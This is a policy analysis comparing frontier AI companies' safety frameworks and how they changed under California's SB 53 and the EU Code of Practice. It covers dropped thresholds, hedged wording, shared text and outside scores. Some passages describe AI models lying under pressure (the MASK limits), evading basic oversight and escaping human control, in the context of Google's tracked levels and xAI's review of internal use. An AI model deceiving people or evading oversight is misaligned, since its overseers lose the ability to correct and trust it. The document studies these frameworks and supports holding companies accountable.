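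xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version written for SB 53, repeats both limits word for word. Most of the document is the August text under a new title. A footnote and a page number from the August version even appear in the middle of a sentence about a biology test, evidently because someone pasted them in with the surrounding text.

xAI's edits for California were short. It added references to outside standards, audits by the staff responsible for each risk, monitoring for critical incidents, and a review of internal use for "oversight evasion" before a wide rollout. Each addition addresses an item on the statute's list. xAI also replaced its own definition of catastrophe, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, with the statute's, which lowers the casualty figure to 50 and counts serious injuries as well as deaths. But the statute's definition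 leaves out cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure that humans direct throughout, which xAI's August definition had included.

On 1 January 2026, California gained the power to enforce two limits that xAI had originally set voluntarily. Six months later, xAI removed both.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Same | No limit |
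| Dishonesty on MASK | Below 1 in 2 | Same | No limit |
| Tests named | Six | Same six | None |
| Scale of catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | SB 53's definition | No figure |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | Not covered | Defined |
| Full risk assessment | No schedule | No schedule | At least once a year |

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) says that the company reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a residual risk, but it doesn't set out any tiers. It also describes how xAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold, without stating a threshold. Unlike the earlier versions, it doesn't list the steps toward a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok, xAI's model, must withhold detailed help, such as getting around supply controls or growing pathogens in animal cells.

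The tiers may be in the unredacted framework that the AI Office receives, but California can enforce only the published version. The June document also has no changelog and gives no reason for dropping the limits, although SB 53 calls for a justification.

### Whether the limits measured catastrophic risk

The loss of the MASK limit matters less because it was a poor measure of danger. A model could lie in 49% of the pressured cases and still pass, and a model that lies under pressure would not necessarily escape human control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published soon after the August policy, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". In the LessWrong version, the critic called both limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence of safety.

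The biology limit was more closely related to the danger, since it measured whether the model withheld restricted information. How much protection it offers depends on what an attacker needs. Suppose each restricted question has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer. An attacker who asks 20 questions then has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), but one who needs answers to five particular questions, and asks each only once, has about one chance in three million (0.05⁵). Real attackers would rephrase a question and try again, so their chances lie between these. xAI never said how many answers or attempts it had in mind, so a reader couldn't tell how much risk the limit allowed.

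The limits also left out tasks a model carries out as an agent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April while both limits still applied, reported that the model complied with at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even when users tried to break its safeguards. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks, the violation rate was 30%. The chat results make it unlikely that xAI dropped the biology limit because Grok was failing it, although the limit referred to a different test.

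Still, even a badly chosen number lets outsiders catch a company departing from its policy. After xAI excused a coding model from the MASK limit, the critique could point out that the policy made no exception for coding and that xAI hadn't said whether it met the biology limit. Outsiders have nothing comparable to check in the June version, since xAI promises only that risks will be "acceptable". Removing the limits probably reduced the public's protection only a little, but it made it much harder to hold xAI to its policy.

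### What xAI added in June

xAI also added a good deal. It now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists events that may prompt a smaller one, such as a serious incident. For each risk, it will collect outside information, test the model, model how harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. It will develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, whereas the old limits applied only to deployment. It also deleted a passage saying that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark.

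The security chapter also improved. In August, xAI claimed only that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It now promises to set a written security goal and review it every year. The goal will list the attackers that xAI's security must stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups.

Most of these additions follow the Code, often in its own terms, and xAI cites it in footnotes. The June document doesn't mention California and no longer includes the December sentence about internal use and oversight evasion. The new commitments mostly describe procedures without defining what counts as a pass. For example, xAI writes that its evaluations "may include" trials of how much a model helps people, but doesn't promise to run one. It covers CBRN, loss of control and cyber offense in separate passages, but only defines harmful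 manipulation.

xAI's risk analysis clearly changed only on cyberattacks. In August and December, xAI reported that outside tests put its models below a human professional, so it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests. In June it wrote that frontier models could already provide "meaningful uplift" in finding targets, developing exploits and running attacks, and it described additional testing and monitoring. Better models are a more likely reason for this change than the law.

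### Google's new capability levels

Google built version 3.0 of its framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but less than severe. Google must now assess and reduce some risks earlier, but a model at a tracked level doesn't need the safety case (a structured argument) that Google requires at a critical level.

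A model reaches the tracked level for CBRN weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack that causes significant but not severe harm. Google doesn't say where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, so if a model could help someone kill 200 people, an evaluator couldn't tell from the text which level applied. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at GovAI, also criticizes the lack of a clear boundary.

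The other tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. This wording is almost unchanged from version 3.0, where it was only an illustration with no rule for accepting the risk. Google now promises to periodically assess a model at this level, including its high-risk uses inside the company, and to add further safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. This is a real advance, although the GovAI post fairly calls the definition vague, since Google doesn't say which tests would determine whether a model has reached this level.

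Google also removed the higher level described in version 3.0, at which it could not detect or rule out the danger even by monitoring a model's written reasoning. Version 3.1 has no equivalent, and its changelog doesn't list the removal.

### Google's risk process and security

Version 3.1 has five steps. Google identifies the risks, assesses how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 had three steps: identification, analysis, and a decision on acceptance and safeguards. These closely resembled the sequence in METR's sample framework, which draws mainly on the Code. So the older version already had the Code's basic structure, and the main change in the new one is that Google assesses risk separately before and after safeguards.

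The longer description also narrows the trigger for retesting. Under version 3.0, Google would reassess a new version of a model if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Now Google must also believe that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable. A version that got much better at chemistry would have triggered a reassessment under the old rule, but Google could now skip the reassessment if it decided that its reasons still held, although it may run quicker tests to check. The changelog describes this change only as "more detail on our risk management process".

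For misuse risks, Google raised its recommended protection of model weights from Security Level 2 on the RAND scale, which Anthropic also uses, to what it calls Level 2+. The additions are meant to stop insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, and "may include" insider-risk teams, identity checks, searches for tampering in training data, and a round-the-clock response team. The new level remains a recommendation, and Google can still accept weaker security if, for instance, that security matches what others apply to similar models.

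Google's new governance section is three sentences long. Google describes its structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews include ways to escalate a problem. It names no officer or committee. The GovAI post notes that readers can't learn who may block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Almost any large company could publish the same section, so it is the clearest example of boilerplate in the three rewrites.

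### Which of Google's changes follow the law

Google names neither law in version 3.1, though a footnote links to Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework, so we have to infer the connections. Several changes fit the Code. The Code requires tiers for loss of control, and version 3.0 had left misalignment outside its rules for accepting risk. The Code also calls for signatories to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state groups. Google's stated reason for Level 2+ is protection against both.

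Some smaller edits more likely come from California's law, SB 53. Version 3.0 mostly discussed the theft of model weights, and Google has now added "unauthorized modification" throughout, a phrase that SB 53 uses. The governance section very briefly covers another topic on California's list.

Two edits look like legal caution. In version 3.0, Google promised to update the framework at least once a year, but it now promises only to review it. That is close to California's minimum, which the law firm ZwillGen summarizes as a yearly review with an update if necessary. Google also deleted "reliably" from its statement that its process would let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. Neither edit is in the changelog. Another unlisted edit made the text firmer. Version 3.0 gave its conditions for accepting the risk of a model past a critical level only as examples,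 while version 3.1 states them as requirements.

The GovAI post calls the update a meaningful improvement overall and notes that it was the first version without a press release. That assessment seems right for the tracked levels and the security standard. It is harder to defend for governance, where the update includes the required description but with almost no content.

### Meta's revised thresholds

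Meta made the most extensive changes. Its 2025 text covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta treated a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a described route to a catastrophe. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, uses a lower standard for most purposes and attaches different consequences to each level.

| Level | 2025 | April 2026 |
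|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
| High | Gives significant help toward a scenario without enabling it: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
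| Moderate | Gives no significant help: release | Could not substantially contribute: deploy |

The old standard was very hard to meet. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) explains that a model uniquely enables a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a competitor released a similar model, Meta's would arguably no longer uniquely enable the scenario. Under the new standard, a model only has to be "a material factor", which is close to SB 53's "materially contribute". More models should therefore reach the higher levels.

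Meta has replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", but the difference in practice is smaller than the labels suggest, because the old policy also let development resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards. The old policy even let Meta lower a model's rating without changing the model. If Meta found that another barrier still stood between the model and a catastrophe, it could add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and run the assessment again. The new text has no such procedure.

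Meta's new policy gives two different conditions for continuing to develop a critical model. In the main text, Meta will continue only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. In the table of thresholds, it may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't define. Some specific commitments have also become vaguer. The old introduction said that Meta would "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and the new introduction omits those words. Meta also used to limit access to a critical model to "a small number of experts", but now promises only "heightened access controls".

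Company strategy may explain part of the change. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in the same week as the framework, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems. The old framework included a sentence assuming that Meta would continue to release models openly, so that anyone could download the weights. The new one omits that sentence and distinguishes closed releases from open ones. If a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards, and refusing to release it may be the only dependable protection. "Deploy with mitigations" is a more reasonable rule for a model that stays on Meta's servers, so Meta might have made this change even without SB 53.

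### Meta's new numbers and named officers

Meta wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet define a fixed set of metrics for dangerous capability, but in 2026 it published several. For cyberattacks, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and won't deploy it until harder tests are complete. The threshold is sensitive because a model can reach it while failing most attempts. If all the challenges were equally difficult, a success rate of about 13% per attempt would be enough to solve 75% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

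Meta's limits for safeguards are looser. On BioTIER, a set of questions that could support work on biological weapons, models rated above moderate must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under attack. Meta also requires models that reach certain capabilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours, to score at least 40% on MASK. If the score is the share of answers that aren't lies, that minimum allows more lying than the limit xAI dropped in June.

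Meta's old framework had nothing like these limits. Meta calls them "illustrative" and says it may change the tests or thresholds, so a court might not treat them as binding. But readers can still compare them with the preparedness reports that Meta promises to publish for its frontier releases.

Several other additions match California's list. The old policy left release decisions to "a leadership team", while the new one names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta uses the statute's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in one definition of a frontier model, adds loss of control as a risk, and promises to give the authorities summaries of risks from internal use. It also adds plans for serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the main duties that SB 53 introduced. Meta's document doesn't cover harmful manipulation.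 Google and xAI, which signed the Code, do cover it, which supports the view that they included it because of the Code.

Meta described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". Unlike xAI, it published a changelog, which records the shift from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The changelog omits version 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute dated to July 2025. It also gives no reason for the new thresholds, although Meta promises a justification in the same document.

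### One document or two

The GovAI post tentatively welcomes Google's choice not to write a separate compliance framework, and mentions an earlier post arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need theirs either.

Using a single document makes more of a company's promises enforceable. When xAI excused a coding model from its MASK limit in 2025, critics could only complain. If it had done so in the first half of 2026, California's Attorney General could have sued, because xAI's framework under SB 53 included the same limit. With a single document, employees and outsiders also don't have to work out which of two documents applies, or why they define catastrophe differently.

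But enforceability also gives a company a reason to promise less, and a company with a single document can escape liability for a commitment only by deleting that commitment. xAI removed its limits within six months of their becoming enforceable and did not keep them in a second policy. OpenAI's promise to halt development, by contrast, remains in its Preparedness Framework.

Both arguments depend on a realistic chance of enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so a case would have to begin with a press report, a whistleblower or the Attorney General's own suspicion. If such cases are rare, a single document gains little from being enforceable, and a company risks little by leaving bold promises in it. Putting such promises in a separate policy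 does not guarantee that they last either, since Anthropic removed its pause commitment from one.

The choice between one document and two therefore depends on whether a company would keep its most demanding promises once a state could enforce them. xAI did not, and Google had few numbers to remove. Meta added numbers to its single document but labeled them as examples, which gives readers something to check while limiting its legal exposure. For a company that promises little beyond the legal minimum, a second document mostly adds confusion. A company that has made a promise as demanding as halting development is more likely to keep that promise in writing if it can use a separate policy, although the public then has less power to enforce it.

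## The same clauses side by side: hedging and shared wording

Nearly every safety framework covers four decisions: when the company holds back a model, how it accepts residual risk, when it consults outside experts, and when it repeats a risk assessment. Because the subject stays the same, comparing these clauses helps show whether companies write more vaguely for a regulator. The compliance texts compared here are OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 and the framework xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The voluntary texts are version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3 of Anthropic's RSP.

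A clause is easy to check if it names a responsible person or body, a trigger, an action, a deadline and a measurable standard. The table shows which of the first four elements each clause contains. None of the documents sets a measurable limit on how much risk may remain.

| Clause | OpenAI, governance framework | xAI, June 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, RSP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
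| Holding back a model | Trigger, action | Trigger, action | Person, trigger, action | Person, trigger, action, but only under certain competitive conditions |
| Accepting residual risk | Action | Action | Person, action | Person, action, deadline |
| Consulting outside experts | None | No clause | Trigger and action, both at OpenAI's discretion | Body, trigger, action, deadline, for some reports |
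| Repeating the assessment | Trigger, action, deadline | Action, deadline | Trigger, action | Trigger, action, deadline |

We know of no published readability scores or counts of hedging words for safety frameworks. Zhu counts changes in commitments rather than words, and Samadi discusses the language of several frameworks without counting anything. We compared four selected clauses by reading them, and other clauses might give a different result.

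### Holding back a model

In its governance framework, OpenAI writes that if residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless the company adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". xAI promises to "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. xAI's promise is broader because it also covers development. Both companies state a condition and an action, but neither names the person who judges the risk or says what level is acceptable.

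The Preparedness Framework leaves the same decision to the chief executive or a designee and ties it to the High threshold, so readers can at least ask whether a model has reached High. They can't tell when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even though OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better but still "underspecified".

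Version 3.1 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the weakest of the four on this point, because the delays it promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic must delay until it has "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" when it has a clear lead, but it "will not necessarily delay" when it is only trying to match one competitor's better safeguard. The two compliance frameworks contain no such conditions, so their wording is firmer.

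### Accepting the remaining risk

In its governance framework, OpenAI says it accepts residual risk by reviewing its risk tiers and including "appropriate safety margins". A model within acceptable levels "may be approved", but OpenAI doesn't say by whom. The passage is more specific about method. OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and prompting may later draw out more. It also says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out.

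The voluntary policies name the decision-makers. OpenAI's again names the chief executive or a designee. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback on it, including any objections from employees, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

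Naming the people who can accept risk doesn't determine how much they may accept. Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so a more dangerous model could pass if the company expected greater benefits.

### Consulting outside experts

The clearest hedge in the governance framework is in the section on outside experts, where OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them. All three sentences in the section depend on "may", so OpenAI could consult nobody and still comply. Elsewhere, OpenAI does list expert consultations and third-party evaluations among the evidence it considers when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. xAI has no separate clause on outside experts and mentions expert interviews only as one possible source of information.

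The European Commission's Code uses a firmer verb, so this weak one did not come from the EU. Under the Code, signatories "will" give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A company can skip these steps only if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed.

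A further rule requires outside evaluations for the risk assessment itself. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions, one for models that are similarly safe to one that already complies and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. California requires developers only to describe how they approach the use of third parties, which they can do by writing "we may consult them."

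The voluntary policies hedge here too. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to third-party testing when it thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available and feasible. Anthropic says it will "usually also seek feedback" from outside experts on its Risk Reports. But Anthropic also takes on duties that are harder to avoid. If a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, the company must send it to an outside reviewer within a week of giving it to the board. About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

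### Repeating the assessment

Companies are most exact about timing. xAI will carry out a full assessment at least once a year, and OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Anthropic sets an interval of three to six months for its Risk Reports, and each report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The Preparedness Framework sets no interval and relies on events, such as a new model or a significant change in how people can use one.

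The compliance frameworks are less firm than the European Commission's Code about the lighter tests run between full assessments. The Code says that signatories "will continuously" assess risk throughout a model's life, partly through such tests at set trigger points. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them, and xAI that it "may also" run them. Under either wording, a company could run none between two full assessments.

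### Weak verbs and undefined standards

The four clauses contain two kinds of vagueness. The word "may" in "we may solicit input" leaves the company with no duty to act. The clause "we will not deploy a model whose risk exceeds acceptable levels" does commit the company, but it doesn't define "acceptable levels".

Suppose a developer estimates that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. An executive who accepts any risk below 1 in 100 would release the model, while one who accepts at most 1 in 10,000 would hold it back. Both would keep the promise not to exceed acceptable levels, so readers can't tell from the promise which threshold the developer uses.

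Even so, a firm verb gives a regulator something to investigate. A developer would breach its commitment if internal emails showed that it had judged a risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, or if it had never made the judgment. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable, and an investigator could ask for that document. "May solicit" gives a regulator nothing similar to investigate, because a company that never asks anyone has done nothing wrong.

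One kind of vagueness is also easier for a company to remove than the other. A company knows whether it intends to hire outside testers, so it can replace "may" with "will" whenever it likes. Defining acceptable risk is harder because researchers have no agreed method for estimating the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes this when it asks developers for a "strong argument" instead of a fixed list of safeguards. It warns that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's. Some standards are therefore undefined partly because the science is unsettled, but a company could still publish a rough limit and revise it later.

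A simple count of hedging words would misclassify some clauses. xAI's promise to proceed only if risks are acceptable would count as unhedged because it contains no weak verb. Anthropic's statement that it "may also voluntarily include" extra models in a Risk Report would count as a hedge, although it only leaves the company free to disclose more. A useful count would have to classify each "may" by what it permits and each "will" by whether the standard attached to it is defined.

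### How much of the hedging comes from the law

Companies used undefined standards before the laws, when no regulator was going to enforce the text. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used the phrase "acceptable levels" in October 2024, a month before the first draft of the Code. The summary at the front of version 2.2 (2025), published four months before Newsom signed SB 53, describes a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI carried the phrase "sufficiently minimize" from its voluntary policy into its compliance framework.

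Weak verbs are harder to attribute to one kind of framework. The voluntary policies use many, but in several places the compliance frameworks are also weaker than the European Commission's Code, which they are supposed to implement. This happens with outside evaluation, the lighter tests, and what a company does about a risk it finds unacceptable. For unacceptable risks, signatories to the Code "will" withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

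xAI follows the structure of that passage but writes "xAI may". It keeps the new assessment almost word for word. In place of the other steps, it lists reserving some features for trusted partners and varying features by type of customer. Withdrawal and recall are missing from the list, although xAI says elsewhere that it may temporarily shut down a system during an incident. xAI still promises to take "appropriate measures" before it proceeds, so the main commitment survives, but readers no longer know what those measures must include.

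This pattern fits the incentive argument. California can enforce the published text but not the Code, so a company gains from writing "may" in the published text even if the Code obliges it to act. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from two companies whose frameworks share much of their wording. The versions the AI Office holds may also say "will".

OpenAI has a more innocent reason for not naming decision-makers. It leaves those details to the Preparedness Framework, and repeating them would have meant keeping two texts consistent. xAI has no second document that could supply them.

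### The sentences that xAI shares with OpenAI

The passages on residual risk in xAI's and OpenAI's frameworks share two consecutive sentences, identical in all 53 words. They describe how the company weighs the scale and probability of harm against its safeguards, and then how it reviews its tiers and margins. Two legal or technical writers might independently arrive at the same phrase, but not at the same 53 words. In the American stock-market research, risk sections from different companies shared only about 2% of their three-word sequences.

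The governance sections are nearly as close. They share a sentence, with little changed beyond a "the" and the names of the companies and documents. In it, both companies say that they have designed their "internal governance structures and practices" to satisfy the laws that apply to them, and then describe "ongoing legal and compliance reviews".

What xAI leaves out is more revealing than what it shares:

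- Just before the shared sentences on residual risk, OpenAI explains that it treats test results as a lower bound on ability. xAI has no such explanation.
- Just after them, OpenAI gives its practice of treating a model as past a threshold when in doubt. xAI omits this too.
- Both companies say that they check test results against other evidence, "such as human expert red-teaming" (attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave). OpenAI's list continues with expert consultations and third-party evaluations, and xAI's stops there.
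- After the shared sentences on governance, OpenAI names the two companies responsible under each law and a board that oversees the risk. xAI's section ends.

xAI thus has the sentences that any developer could use and lacks those that describe a particular method or organization. One further sentence looks like a paraphrase. OpenAI refers to "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and xAI to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

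The shared residual-risk sentences do not appear in the Code's rules on accepting risk, so those rules can't explain the match. The simplest explanation is that xAI copied from OpenAI, which published its framework about a month before xAI's took effect. But the texts alone can't rule out that both companies used the same outside law firm or the same unpublished draft.

### What xAI took from the Code

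Other passages in xAI's framework clearly follow the Code, which xAI cites in its footnotes. The Code lists eight ways to gather information about a risk, beginning with web searches, literature reviews and market analyses. xAI lists the same eight in the same order. Both lists end with participatory research on "the effects of models on natural persons, including vulnerable groups".

xAI's list of possible evaluations, from question sets to "proxy evaluations for classified materials", also matches the Code item for item. Here "may include" isn't a retreat, because the Code offers the same methods only as examples. For monitoring after release, the Code gives eleven examples and xAI uses four of them, keeping the brackets in "(anonymous) reporting channels" and "(serious) incident reporting forms". Bug bounties and support for independent research are among the seven it leaves out.

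One missing word suggests that nobody read the borrowed text closely. In the Code, monitoring helps a company decide "whether a Model Report update is necessary", meaning whether to revise the document it sends to the AI Office. xAI's version omits "Report", so monitoring shows "whether a model update is necessary", which refers to changing the model itself. xAI may have intended this, but an editing slip seems more likely.

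A more serious problem is that xAI repeats an instruction without publicly carrying it out. The Code requires signatories to define criteria for accepting risk, justify them, and apply them to each risk with a safety margin. xAI states in nearly the same words that it applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk with a margin, but it doesn't say what the criteria are. Its sentence summarizes the duty accurately but adds no information about Grok.

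Similar subject matter is much weaker evidence of legal influence than similar wording. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets excerpts from voluntary company documents beside the measures in a draft of the Code. Company policies already covered many of the draft's topics, so a later framework that covers them could be following industry practice. That is a less likely explanation if the framework shares a distinctive phrase with the Code, or an unusual list in the same order.

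### How a template spreads wording

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how companies could end up with the same text without copying one another. In the November version, METR labels the text that comes from the EU rules or SB 53, and the rest includes example methods and best practices. That version also has a section on risk reports about internal use that is not in the August version, which METR wrote before SB 53 became law.

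The definition of loss of control is one example of wording that spread through the Code. METR follows the Code in defining it as the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". OpenAI and xAI use the same words. OpenAI then shortens the Code's list of causes and includes self-improvement twice.

A company can borrow a commitment's structure but weaken its terms, as OpenAI does with the rule on repeating risk assessments. Under METR's template, a developer repeats its full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer. OpenAI has the same interval and the same three exceptions in the same order. But it promises only to decide whether to update its report, and its first exception applies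 if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed.

METR's template is also more specific than either company's framework about when to run the lighter tests. Its triggers include each doubling of effective compute and the point before a new team gets access to the model. The August version also gives an example of a measurable cyber tier, defined as a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR left blanks for companies to explain their reasoning, such as why they chose their trigger points.

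Copying more of METR's template would therefore have made both frameworks easier to check. But METR says that the template isn't state-of-the-art and doesn't represent what it would recommend if there were no regulation. A company that adopted it unchanged would have a detailed framework without having analyzed its own models.

### What identical wording proves

Shared sentences show that at least one company did not write that part of its framework from an analysis of its own risks. They don't show that the companies manage risk in the same way, or that either manages it badly, because companies can carry out the same written policy differently and get very different results. A company might also use standard language in the public version and put its own analysis in the fuller document for the AI Office.

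A sentence that is informative in one framework can be empty in another. OpenAI and xAI both say they review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI follows this with tables of tiers, though it gives none for harmful manipulation, while xAI's public framework has no tiers at all.

Borrowing a sentence like this also carries a legal risk, because it describes a company's practices and must be true of the company that publishes it. If xAI had no risk tiers in any internal document either, the statement could be materially false. California's Attorney General could sue over it, but would first need a reason to ask for the tiers. The AI Office has both unredacted frameworks, so it can more easily check whether the tiers exist and how similar the frameworks are.

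## How outside reviewers have scored the frameworks

Several organizations have graded whole frameworks against fixed criteria, which avoids comparing only a few selected clauses. Most graded only voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers Anthropic's compliance framework, but its reviewers gave the company one grade for both documents. None of them has scored a company's voluntary policy and compliance framework separately, so their results are only indirect evidence of how the two differ.

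### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, produced the most detailed scores. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* reported on its ratings in July 2025. That December, SaferAI released a fuller assessment of the twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Zhu calls it the most thorough assessment to date.

SaferAI based its criteria on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It grouped them under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total:

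- identification, or how a company looks for risks;
- analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it accepts and which thresholds it sets;
- treatment, or its safeguards and how it checks that they work;
- governance, or who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it describes the practice. Saying that the company "may" do something scores lower than saying that it will. One criterion is whether the company states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI scored 10% on this because it puts numbers on severe harm but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

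All the documents were voluntary policies, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google's framework. Anthropic had published its compliance framework by the time SaferAI finished, but SaferAI kept to the RSP because it judged the RSP "more comprehensive".

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
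|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The Canadian company Cohere had the lowest total, at 8%. The last row of the table shows that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, and the company could reach it by writing only what other companies had already written.

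The gap between the median and the best available practice is widest in governance. Banks and aviation companies have long used board committees, risk officers and audits, so an AI company can adopt them without inventing anything. The best available practice scores lowest in analysis and evaluation, at 39%, probably because nobody yet knows how to set a well-founded limit on the risk from an AI model. If that is right, a law can quickly get companies to describe their committees, but it will have more trouble getting them to set good thresholds.

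Some practices were almost entirely missing. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds.

SaferAI also gave no company more than 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. This seems inconsistent with the 5% limit on answers to restricted questions in xAI's August 2025 policy, though SaferAI may have counted that limit as a measure of the model's danger rather than of its safeguards. Meta's 2026 framework would presumably score better because it sets a minimum refusal rate for questions about biological weapons.

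A company whose framework text scores higher isn't necessarily safer. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google because Meta's framework had more explicit commitments, while Google's relied more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts factors such as safety research, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

Companies outside the five that lead in capabilities got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, an Emirati company, came third overall with 24%, although SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The researchers suggest that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes it easier to publish ambitious documents. This fits the incentive argument, because a company risks little by making a precise promise that nobody is likely to test.

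### Scores before and after a revision

Google and xAI revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost credit on several criteria. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In the August policy, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so.

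Version 2.0 of Google's framework named three internal councils that might review its plans, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Google also made its threshold for AI research less exact, replacing the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress with a reference to "historical rates".

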